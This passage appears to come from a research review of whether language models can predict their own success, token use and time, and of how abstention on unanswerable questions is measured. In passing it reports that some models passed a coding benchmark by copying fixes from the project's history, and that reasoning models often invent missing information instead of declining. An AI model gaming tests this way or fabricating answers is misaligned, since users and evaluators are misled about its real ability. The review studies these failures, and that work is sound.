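For all three models, the AUROC was higher before the repair than after it, although the forecaster had less information then. This effect may not be real, because none of the differences is statistically significant. GPT's AUROC of 0.62, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75. By luck alone, the earlier forecast would score higher for all three models one time in eight, and more often if some of the 100 problems misled all of them. Barkan and colleagues found no general advantage for early forecasts in their larger sample. If the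 effect is real, Kaddour and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation. They suggest that a plausible-looking change draws attention away from how hard the problem is. In one case, the forecaster gave 45% beforehand because the repair depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy change, it gave 82%, but the change failed.

Looking for bugs lowered the models' forecasts, which was bound to improve calibration because the forecasts had been so far above the success rate. If the models were finding real bugs, their forecasts should have fallen further on repairs that failed than on those that succeeded. GPT's fell by about the same amount on both, 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, so subtracting a fixed amount from its ordinary forecasts would have worked as well. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8,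 which suggests that they were finding real bugs. One example supports this. A repair that failed had added a new field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would drop the field again and gave it 25%. But with only 22 successes for Gemini and 27 for Claude, neither model's difference was statistically significant. Looking for bugs also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 per problem against $0.23.

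Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts when the repair was a quarter, half and three-quarters done. Confidence fell during the work, whereas Barkan and colleagues had often seen it rise. Claude's average fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, then rose to 61% once the change was finished. It fell slightly more on the repairs that succeeded than on those that failed, so using the drop to decide which repairs to abandon would have been slightly worse than chance. Gemini was the exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the work to a fresh copy, which may have given lower forecasts because the work was unfinished. Neither study tested this explanation.

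A model might favour its own work, which could inflate its forecasts. On 25 problems, GPT estimated a 74% chance of success for its own changes and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Kaddour and colleagues describe this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini. A simpler reading is that both models rated GPT's changes about 20 points higher. GPT solved more problems overall, so that preference may have been justified.

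A much cruder signal that a run is going badly is that it has gone on for a long time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same task by two small Qwen agents in a simulated household. The agents' confidence at each step had an AUROC of about 0.65. The number of steps taken so far, which involves no judgement by the model, had an AUROC of 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other. Confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 and 0.62 when runs were compared at the same step, so it contained some information beyond the step count.

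### When the tests are wrong

In both SWE-bench studies, a repair counts as a failure if it fails the benchmark's tests. If the tests reject correct work, a model that was rightly confident will look overconfident.

Audits have found many flawed problems in two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers in February to switch from Verified to Pro. According to the blog Useful Machines, OpenAI had audited 138 Verified problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the full set, not counting any flawed ones among the other 362. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was also broken. An independent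 audit by one programmer, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the Pro problems unsolvable.

Broken problems could explain a larger share of GPT's and Claude's overconfidence than of Gemini's. Suppose that 30 of Kaddour and colleagues' 100 problems have tests that reject every solution, and that the models really solve these problems as often as the others. GPT's 35 successes then all come from the 70 sound problems, so its real success rate is 50%. The same calculation gives 31% for Gemini and 39% for Claude. This correction shrinks the gap between forecast and actual success from 38 points to 23 for GPT, from 55 to 46 for Gemini, and from 34 to 22 for Claude. At the extreme, if the models had solved all 30 broken problems, Claude's gap would be only 4 points (61% forecast, 57% achieved), but Gemini's would still be 25.

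Wrong labels also lower the AUROC, though not by much here. If a share *f* of the recorded failures are really successes, and they get the same forecasts as other successes, then

measured AUROC = (1 − *f*) · true AUROC + *f*/2

On the assumptions above, 15 of GPT's 65 recorded failures are actually correct work, so *f* is 0.23. Its measured AUROC of 0.58 after the repair would then mean a true AUROC of about 0.60. Faulty tests may therefore explain much of the overconfidence, but they can't explain why the forecasts separate successes from failures so poorly.

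These estimates probably favour the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the flawed problems as too strict, too vague or misleading. Only a test that is too strict clearly turns correct work into a failure. If the description is too vague, a good forecaster could notice and lower its forecast. Models also sometimes pass when they shouldn't. The Decoder reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the fix from the project's history. Counting a copied fix as a success makes a model look less overconfident than it is.

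The contract experiment has a related weakness. To get tasks that any model would fail, Barkan and colleagues chose the 193 BigCodeBench tasks that every model they had tested failed. If any BigCodeBench tasks have tests that no correct solution can pass, they will be among these 193. A model that accepted a contract for one of them lost a dollar, though its solution may have been correct.

Reviewers could separate overconfidence from bad labels by judging whether each repair is correct without seeing the forecasts or the test results. They would have to include repairs that passed, because an audit of failures alone can find correct repairs marked wrong but not incorrect repairs marked right, so it can only make the models look better. Researchers could then recalculate the scores on the sound problems alone, where any remaining gap between forecast and actual success would be overconfidence.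 It would also help if models gave two forecasts, the probability that the repair is correct and the probability that it will pass the tests. A model that gave 90% to the first and 40% to the second on a badly tested problem would be showing good judgement that a single forecast can't reveal.

An easier check is to keep only tasks that another model has passed. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gives an example from terminal tasks, where an agent works by typing commands. The small model Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success on one task and failed all 32 attempts. The much larger GLM-5.2 also forecast 88% and passed 26 of 32. The task was evidently solvable, so an impossible test is unlikely to explain Qwen's failures.

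Their study, published in October 2026, is also one of the few to cover newer models. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone. On a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2's forecasts were 13 points too high on average, compared with 22 for the small model Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. Each task was attempted 32 times, so the success rates are much more reliable than in a study with one attempt per task. GLM's overconfidence is mild compared with what Kaddour and colleagues found, but the tasks were also easier for it. It solved 73% of the first set, so its forecasts there could be at most 27 points too high on average. Its Brier score on that set was 0.21, and always forecasting 73% would have scored 0.20 or better, so even the best of the three models seems to have predicted its success no better than its base rate would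 have.

### Forecasts of cost and time

Models can also predict how many tokens or how much time a task will take. Faulty tests are not a problem for these predictions, because they can be compared directly with the measured token count or time.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on each SWE-bench Verified problem. The models could explore the project's code first but not attempt the repair. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. All eight models predicted too few tokens, especially input tokens.

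That last error may arise because the model rereads the whole conversation at each round. If a repair takes 40 rounds and each adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends up 80,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1.64 million tokens. A forecast that counted the text only once would be too low by a factor of about 20.

Forecasting can be expensive. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the prediction cost more than twice as much as the repair. With GPT-5.2, it cost less than 6% as much as the repair and still reached a moderate correlation. *TokenCast* (2026) avoids the expense by calculating a forecast from the record of the run, without asking the model, and updating it as the agent works.

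Asking again during the task helps only a little. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded runs by five models in four settings, including software repairs, a box-pushing puzzle and a simulated warehouse. It then replayed each run to the same model, asking it at every turn either to estimate how much more of the budget it would use, as a range, or to say that success was impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the model underestimated this amount more often than it overestimated it. On successful software repairs, the true amount fell inside GPT-5.2's range 44% of the time and inside Claude Opus 4.7's 30% of the time. In runs that failed, the models still said success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They mostly recognised failure in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little of the budget.

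Models err in the opposite direction when they predict how long a task will take them. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four families of models on 68 tasks and found that their forecasts were four to seven times too long. Models predicted minutes for work that took them seconds. This may be because they were trained on text about how long people take, though newer models seem to account for the difference between people and themselves. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a small preliminary study, Claude Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself.

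The main study tested three of the newest models on 222 tasks, mostly computer work such as programming and research. Each model forecast how many minutes each task would take it, then did the task in a separate run with no time limit.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual time | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
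| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical error, either way | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |

Across the whole set, the forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual time. Sol's error was larger, but most of it was a consistent overestimate by a factor of three, which a user could correct by dividing its forecasts by three. Fable and Astra had little consistent bias, so their errors would be harder to correct.

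The models did much better when they could read the time. Sol was typically off by 7% when asked afterwards how long a task had taken. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other clues from the record, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to a factor of about 2.6. The accurate answers came from reading the clock, so they are little evidence of any sense of duration.

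Models therefore tend to overestimate their chance of success, underestimate how many tokens they will use and overestimate how long they will take. The studies used different models and tasks, so their results are only loosely comparable, but they are evidence against a general optimism causing all the errors. A model could also predict the number of tokens correctly and still get the time wrong, because it has no direct measure of how fast the provider's computers are running it.

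Some of the error in these forecasts is unavoidable. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on the same problem, and the longest run used about twice as many tokens as the shortest. A forecast at the geometric mean of the two would miss each by a factor of 1.4. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko didn't measure how much running times vary by chance for these runs, but if they vary about as much, chance would account for only a small part of errors of 2.6 to 3.8 times. None of the studies of success forecasts described here includes Fable 5.1, Sol or Astra, so they don't show whether the newest models are as overconfident about succeeding as those of 2025.

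## Do the scores show self-knowledge or only a sense of what is hard?

A model can forecast its own results well without knowing anything about itself. If it expects to fail at multiplying two 30-digit numbers, it may only have noticed that the task would be hard for anyone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model can become more reliable without self-knowledge by lowering its confidence on questions that look difficult. Self-knowledge would have to include something particular to the model, such as which obscure facts it remembers.

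Suppose that 40 of 100 tasks look easy and 60 look hard. A strong model solves all 40 easy-looking tasks, a weak model solves 20 of them, and neither solves any that look hard. Both forecast a 0.9 chance of success for every task that looks easy and 0.1 for every task that looks hard. These identical forecasts contain no information about either model, but the strong model gets a perfect AUROC of 1 and the weak one gets 0.875. The strong model scores higher only because all its failures are on tasks that look hard.

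Some failures can also be hard for every model to spot. In Cacioli's battery, 17 of the 20 models gave wrong answers to all six trick questions in one set, kept every answer and bet that each was right.

### Forecasts by another model

The most direct control is to have a second model forecast the first model's results. If its forecasts are just as accurate, the first model could have made its own forecasts without using any information that only it has.

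In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions. When the models could see the answers they were judging, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers. It also scored higher on MMLU (83.5% against 78.3%), so it was probably checking the answers against what it knew. When the models saw only the questions, neither had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen did so with 78.2%.

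That tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, and a forecaster that always predicted success would have been right about as often as the two models. They may have tied because neither had learned much.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the answers of Gemma3-27B. Its AUROC was 0.81 when it learned from Gemma's record alone and 0.87 when it learned from the records of eight models, which shows more clearly how much models have in common.

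This control can miss real self-knowledge. If two models mostly fail at the same questions, a model that forecasts its own success accurately will also forecast the other's well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for self-knowledge hidden in this way. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading the question) or another model's. The three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

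Across all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, they gave an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine comparisons. On mathematical questions they gave none. This may be because models remember different facts but struggle with the same calculations.

The 5% may be an overestimate because, on these questions, one model is right exactly when the other is wrong. Any sign in the other model's activations that it knows the answer is therefore misleading about whether the first model does. The classifiers may also detect information that the model can't use when asked for a forecast. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that a model's reports matched its own behaviour no better than its general similarity to other models would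 predict.

### One shared sense of difficulty?

*LLM Metacognition*, a study published by the company Pareto AI, argues that 19 leading models share a single sense of difficulty. The researchers took questions from SQuAD, an old reading test, and removed the passages that contain the answers. They asked each model whether it could answer each question, then checked whether it did. In a statistical analysis of the yes and no replies, one common dimension explained 55% of the variation between models. The researchers interpret this to mean that all the models rank the questions in much the same order and differ mainly in how cautious they are.

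But models with perfect self-knowledge would also show a common dimension if they failed many of the same questions. To distinguish self-knowledge from a shared sense of what is hard, the researchers would need to run the same analysis on the models' actual results and see whether the replies had more in common than the results did.

They also tried to reproduce the replies with another model, Mistral-7B. They found the direction in which its activations differ between yes and no, and pushed the activations along it by varying amounts. With the right amount, Mistral's replies matched those of any of the 19 models about 80% of the time. Agreement this high can arise by chance, since two models that each said yes to a random 90% of the questions would agree 82% of the time.

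The best evidence for the study's conclusion is that the models' average confidence had almost no relationship to their average accuracy. If models had self-knowledge, those that can answer more questions should be more confident on average. This result is suggestive at most, because it comes from only 19 models and one dataset, in a company's own web publication.

Any sense of difficulty that models share is not simply a sense of what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models rate how difficult exam questions would be for students, then tested whether each model gave higher ratings to the questions it got wrong. The average AUROC was 0.56, and the best model, GPT-5, reached 0.67. Li and colleagues call this "metacognitive blindness", but the models were shown the correct answers and asked to rate difficulty for students, not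 to forecast their own success.

Difficulty for students is also a poor predictor of difficulty for models. In the medical exam, at least 90% of the models could solve 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. A model could perfectly rate how hard each question is for students and still predict its own mistakes poorly.

### Successes and failures at the same task

Comparing an agent's successful and failed runs of the same task keeps the difficulty constant, so a sense of what is hard can't help the forecast. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* uses this control in ALFWorld, the simulated household described earlier. At each step, the agent states how likely it is to complete the task. The study calculates AUROC in four ways:

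- **Pooled** AUROC compares any step of a successful run with any step of a failed one.
- **Between-task** AUROC replaces each step's confidence with the average for its task, so only differences between tasks count.
- **Within-task** AUROC compares successful and failed runs of the same task.
- **Depth-matched within-task** AUROC also compares only steps with the same number. Without this, confidence that simply fell over time would look predictive, because failed runs last longer.

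The study then trained the agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding it for stating a confidence close to the eventual outcome. The study tried four versions of this reward.

| AUROC | Steps compared | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | First three | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between-task | First three | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within-task | First three | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
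| Depth-matched within-task | All | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

Even before training, the agent was good at telling which tasks it would complete. It was only slightly better than chance at telling which runs of the same task would succeed, and training didn't clearly change this. The test, set in advance, was within-task AUROC over the first three steps, and none of the four versions passed. But only 20 of the 128 tasks had both a success and a failure before training, so the test could easily have missed a small improvement.

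Calibration error fell much more, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from the agent's average confidence falling from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to its low success rate.

In a second text game, TextWorld, within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step. But over the first three steps it was 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.52 for an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format.

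Between-task AUROC can reflect both what an agent knows about its own strengths and what it knows about difficulty in general. Within-task AUROC removes both. Suppose an agent succeeds at one task in 90% of its runs and at another in 10%, and forecasts exactly these figures. It knows its own abilities perfectly, but its within-task AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every run of a task the same forecast.

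The rest is a judgement of how the run is going, which another model might make equally well by reading the record. The study didn't have another model forecast the agent's results, so it can't show how much of the between-task score of 0.83 reflects knowledge particular to the agent.

### Equal base rates and each model's own ceiling

Another approach gives each model its own set of tasks, half of which it solves and half of which it fails. This stops a model from looking better calibrated simply because it solves more tasks. For example, a model that always forecasts an 80% chance of success is well calibrated on a set where it solves 80% of the tasks, but overconfident on a set where it solves 50%.

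Equalizing base rates does not remove the effect of visible difficulty. In the example with 100 tasks, the strong model's new set would contain its 40 successes and 40 of its failures, and its AUROC would still be 1. The weak model's set would contain its 20 successes and 20 randomly chosen failures, about five of which would look easy, so its AUROC would still be about 0.875.

Barkan and colleagues balanced their coding contracts in this way, but they took the unsolvable ones from tasks that every model they tested had failed, so a general sense of difficulty would have been especially useful. A stricter version would match the tasks each model solves with tasks it fails that equally many other models solve. If half of a group of similar models solve each task in the set, knowing what is generally hard no longer helps predict which tasks a particular model will solve. This matching needs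 a large pool of tasks and models, and it removes the cases in which self-knowledge and general difficulty lead to the same prediction.

Evaluators can also compare each model's result with the best result that model could get if it knew in advance which tasks it would solve, as the benchmarks TRIAGE and Meta-HCH-Bench do. A weak model can then get full marks for making the best of its limited ability.

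This removes the direct advantage of solving more tasks, but not the advantage of failing at tasks that look hard. Suppose each success in the example earns $1, each failure costs $1, and both models attempt only the tasks that look easy. The strong model earns $40, 100% of its ceiling. The weak model solves 20 and fails 20, so it earns nothing out of a possible $20. The gap between them is wider than it was under AUROC, though their forecasts are identical.

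### Predicting something other than success

Difficulty matters less when a model has to predict something else about its own behaviour. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) gave 15 models three such tests. In each test, a model made a prediction in one session and did the task in another. Guessing would score 50%.

In the association test, the model listed five words it associated with a target word. It also had to predict which words from a set of options would appear in its list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. Most models predicted far too many matches.

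In the refusal test, the model predicted whether it would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32%, much worse than guessing. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. (Each model judged for itself whether it had answered, which adds some error.)

In the last test, the model ranked four MMLU questions from easiest to hardest for itself, with the answers provided. Ezra and colleagues checked the ranking against whether the model later answered each question correctly and, among questions with the same result, how many tokens it used. Large models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and small ones about 60%. The questions came from different subjects, so a model could beat chance just by knowing that algebra takes more working than geography.

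Ezra and colleagues conclude that models are poor at predicting their own behaviour, and the low scores support this. The scores above 50% don't establish self-knowledge, because the study didn't test other models on the same predictions. Models that learned from similar text may well make similar associations.

In a further experiment, each model had to write a question that it would probably get wrong. Nearly all the models wrote questions they could answer. One small Llama model suggested "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might choose Berlin. A model with a good sense of either its own limits or what is hard for models in general should have done better.

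Across the 15 models, the average score on the three tests correlated 0.59 with general ability, which Ezra and colleagues describe as not very high. With so few models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.85, so the relationship could be strong.

### Do stronger models judge themselves better?

In the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, models' accuracy was only weakly correlated with how selectively they withdrew answers. Cacioli gave 524 items to each of 20 models and reports a correlation of 0.16 between the two measures, which he calls approximately independent. He also describes the two rankings as "largely inverted", but that claim is too strong, because inverted rankings would normally produce a negative correlation.

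Cacioli prints both ranks for 12 of the models, and among these the rank correlation is about −0.19, where a complete reversal would be −1. Even this weak negative correlation depends on two accurate models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a reasoning version of Qwen, which kept nearly all their answers. Without them, the correlation is about +0.33. He also cites his earlier study of four small models as independent support for the inversion, but he later withdrew that finding because the answer checker was faulty.

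Other studies found that stronger models judge themselves better. Kadavath and colleagues reported this for calibration in 2022. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, reports the same pattern in a task called the Delegate Game. A model first answers a set of questions alone. It then sees how well a teammate does on similar questions, and decides for each of its own questions whether to answer it or give it to the teammate. To maximise the team's score, the model should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself.

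The models' choices correlated only modestly with their earlier results, at 0.32 or less. The report then used a regression to control for some surface cues, such as question length. The choices of larger and newer models still tended to depend more on what they knew, with exceptions such as GPT-4.1, which did worse than the older GPT-4o. The regression can't control for unmeasured cues, so part of the apparent self-knowledge may still be a sense of difficulty.

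The choice of measure could produce much of this conflict. Cacioli's selectivity score depends on how readily a model withdraws answers. Suppose two models' confidence separates their right and wrong answers equally well, with an AUROC of 0.76. One withdraws 69% of its wrong answers and 31% of its right ones, and scores 38 points. The other withdraws an answer only when its confidence is very low, so it withdraws 5% of its wrong answers and 0.4% of its right ones, and scores less than 5 points.

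A strong model may have good reason to behave like the second, because if it is right 95% of the time, even its doubtful answers may be worth keeping. In the sample questions that Cacioli prints, the model has to keep or withdraw its answer without being told how much an error matters, so it has to guess how cautious to be. He acknowledges that the result may partly reflect response style. AUROC doesn't depend on how willing a model is to keep its answers, but it tends to favour models that fail on questions that look hard. The regression used for the Delegate Game at least accounts for a general tendency to answer or delegate.

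Comparisons within model families don't settle the question. On the battery's 90 calibration items, selectivity fell from 30 to 11 points as the Qwen models got larger, rose from 17 to 28 across the GPT-5.4 models and stayed near 18 for Gemma. These differences may not mean much, because if a model got 15 of the 90 items wrong, withdrawing three more of its wrong answers would raise its selectivity by 20 points.

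Cacioli plans to ask models for graded confidence instead of a choice between keeping and withdrawing an answer. He could then calculate AUROC on the same items and see whether the accurate models that kept nearly all their answers gave lower confidence to the wrong ones. He would also need another model's forecasts of their results to find out whether their confidence relied on self-knowledge.

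## How is declining to answer measured?

A model has good reason to decline a question if the question has no definite answer or if the model would probably get it wrong. Suppose a vet has put a dog on 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, so no model can answer without it. A question about the date of an obscure treaty does have a definite answer, which some models may have learned and others may not.

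An evaluator can mark the prednisone question as unanswerable once and use that label for every model. But whether a model should decline the treaty question depends on whether that model can answer it correctly, and the evaluator has to make the model answer to find out, as Cacioli's battery does.

Refusing a harmful request is different from declining for lack of knowledge. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may know the answer, so its refusal is not evidence about the limits of its knowledge.

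### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and declining earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

When a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a model that loses 1 point for a wrong answer should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer loses 3 points and to 90% if it loses 9.

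Plain accuracy sets *c* to zero, which makes the threshold zero too, so any guess that could be right raises the expected score. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, suppose a model can answer 60 correctly but can only guess at random on the other 40. It scores 60% if it declines those 40. Guessing would, on average, raise its score to 70% and give the user 30 wrong answers. A penalty of a third of a point per wrong answer would remove the advantage, because the 10 correct guesses would earn 10 points and the 30 wrong ones would lose 10.

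Most benchmarks that developers care about have no such penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that WildBench's scoring guide seems to rate "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with minor fabrications.

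### Four measures of declining

Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 40 are unanswerable. A model declines 30 questions, including 24 of the unanswerable ones. It answers the other 70 and gets 45 right.

- **Recall** is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines: 24/40, or 60%.
- **Precision** is the share of declined questions that really are unanswerable: 24/30, or 80%.
- **Coverage** is the share of all questions that the model answers: 70/100, or 70%.
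- **Selective accuracy** is the share of its answers that are right: 45/70, or about 64%.

None of these measures is enough alone. A model that declined every question would have a recall of 100%, and one that answered only the easiest question would probably have a selective accuracy of 100%. Evaluators therefore need to report recall alongside precision, and selective accuracy alongside coverage.

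Precision and recall also work for questions that have an answer. The questions the model should decline are then the ones it would have got wrong, rather than the unanswerable ones, and high recall means that it declined most of them.

### AbstentionBench

The broadest test of unanswerable questions comes from researchers at Meta. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, brought together 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones that show whether a model declines too much. They sorted the reasons for declining into six groups:

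- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer is a matter of opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, as with the dog's weight.
- It is unclear what the user wants.

A single label for every model doesn't quite suit the questions in the third group, because they have answers, and whether a model's training data could include those answers depends on when the data ended.

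The researchers made three of the datasets themselves from existing maths and science tests. They kept each original question as the answerable version and made an unanswerable version by deleting everything before the last sentence. A word problem might be cut to "How many apples does Tom have left?"

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response is an abstention. Abstentions include saying "I don't know", pointing out what is missing and answering only part of the question. On a sample of responses labelled by people, the judge was right 88% of the time. If it erred equally often in both directions, a model with a true recall of 80% would score about 73%, and one with a true recall of 40% would score about 42%. Measured differences between models would then be about a quarter smaller than the true differences. Errors could also create false differences if the judge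 was less accurate on some models' writing styles. The sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and focused on recall, because precision was generally high. Recall ranged from near-perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Average recall barely changed between the Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. More accurate models were better at declining on some datasets and worse on others. A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described when to decline raised recall without much loss of precision, so at least some of the failures came from how the models interpreted their task.

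The main comparison covered models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which developers have since replaced several times, so its finding about scale may not hold for current models.

### Does training in reasoning make models worse at declining?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding right final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, although the extra working might be expected to help a model notice that a question lacks information. They abstained less even in maths and science, where the extra training had raised accuracy. Often they invented the missing information.

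Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general claim, but results from the Tülu 3 models support the same conclusion. These models include a published version from each stage of training. The first two stages, which used example responses and then comparisons between better and worse responses, mostly improved recall. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, lowered it.

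Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared six more pairs, with up to 32 billion parameters. They told the models that information might be missing and to abstain if it was. The ordinary versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the reasoning versions did the reverse. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training harms abstention. However, the test they report measures the gap between the two kinds of question, which would also shift in the same direction if the training only improved answers to the answerable ones.

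They also report that every reasoning model was worse than people at abstaining. In their experiment, 83 people saw examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, then each labelled six questions as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable". The models had to write a reply and point out, unprompted, that a question was unanswerable. That is probably harder, so the comparison favours people.

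A more recent experiment found that reasoning helps models detect unanswerable questions. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) gave models a pool of about 30 problems and a token budget, and asked them to plan which problems to attempt. They then replaced between a quarter and all of the problems with unanswerable science questions from AbstentionBench. A model counted as detecting an unanswerable question if it left that question out of its plan. They tested ten models both with and without extended reasoning.

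| | Detection, standard | Detection, extended | Discrimination, standard | Discrimination, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

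Discrimination is detection minus the share of answerable questions that the model left out. It can be higher than detection in the table because it excludes the pools where every question was unanswerable. The correction matters for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which seemed to get much worse with extended reasoning when judged by detection alone. Without extended reasoning, the model had also left out many answerable questions.

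With extended reasoning, detection rose in eight of the ten models and discrimination rose in all ten. If reasoning made no difference, discrimination would rise in all ten by chance about one time in a thousand. Even with extended reasoning, the models planned to attempt more than half of the unanswerable questions.

The two studies probably conflict because they varied different things. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after extra training, while Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mostly switched reasoning on and off in an already trained model. Training that rewards only right answers could make a model answer too often, while reasoning before answering could still help it detect missing information. The subject of the questions can't explain the conflict, because Kirichenko and colleagues found lower abstention on the same science dataset.

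Some evidence counts against this explanation. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed level on one dataset and fell on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, and o1 gave mixed results. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tested questions about a robot's surroundings, found that prompting models to think first slightly improved the smallest ones and made those with 8 to 32 billion parameters worse.

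The models' tasks also differed. In AbstentionBench, the model has to tell a user that it can't answer, while in TRIAGE it only has to leave an item off a list and is told that failed attempts use up the budget. A trained habit of answering every question would matter less in TRIAGE. Its format may also have put models without extended reasoning at a disadvantage, because they had to plan for the whole pool of problems without first working through any of them.

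It is also unclear why a model skips a question. TRIAGE's instructions never mention that some questions may be unanswerable, so a model may skip one because it looks difficult or likely to take a lot of work. Discrimination corrects for a general reluctance to attempt problems, but not for a tendency to avoid questions that look odd with their context missing. The study of robots found a similar problem in models trained to abstain. Simple classifiers given only the question's text did as well as those models by using words such as "who" and "design".

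Finally, the models in TRIAGE are mostly newer, and their developers may have trained them on more unanswerable questions. Reasoning is not enough by itself, since four Qwen 3 models tested only with extended reasoning detected between 2% and 13% of the unanswerable questions. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same models the same questions one at a time and in a pool, with reasoning on and off.

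### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Reasoning models often express doubt in their working and then give a definite answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models received maths problems that were missing information or otherwise flawed, and were told to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. They did so for between 17% and 54% of the problems. In the other cases, they either invented what was missing or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

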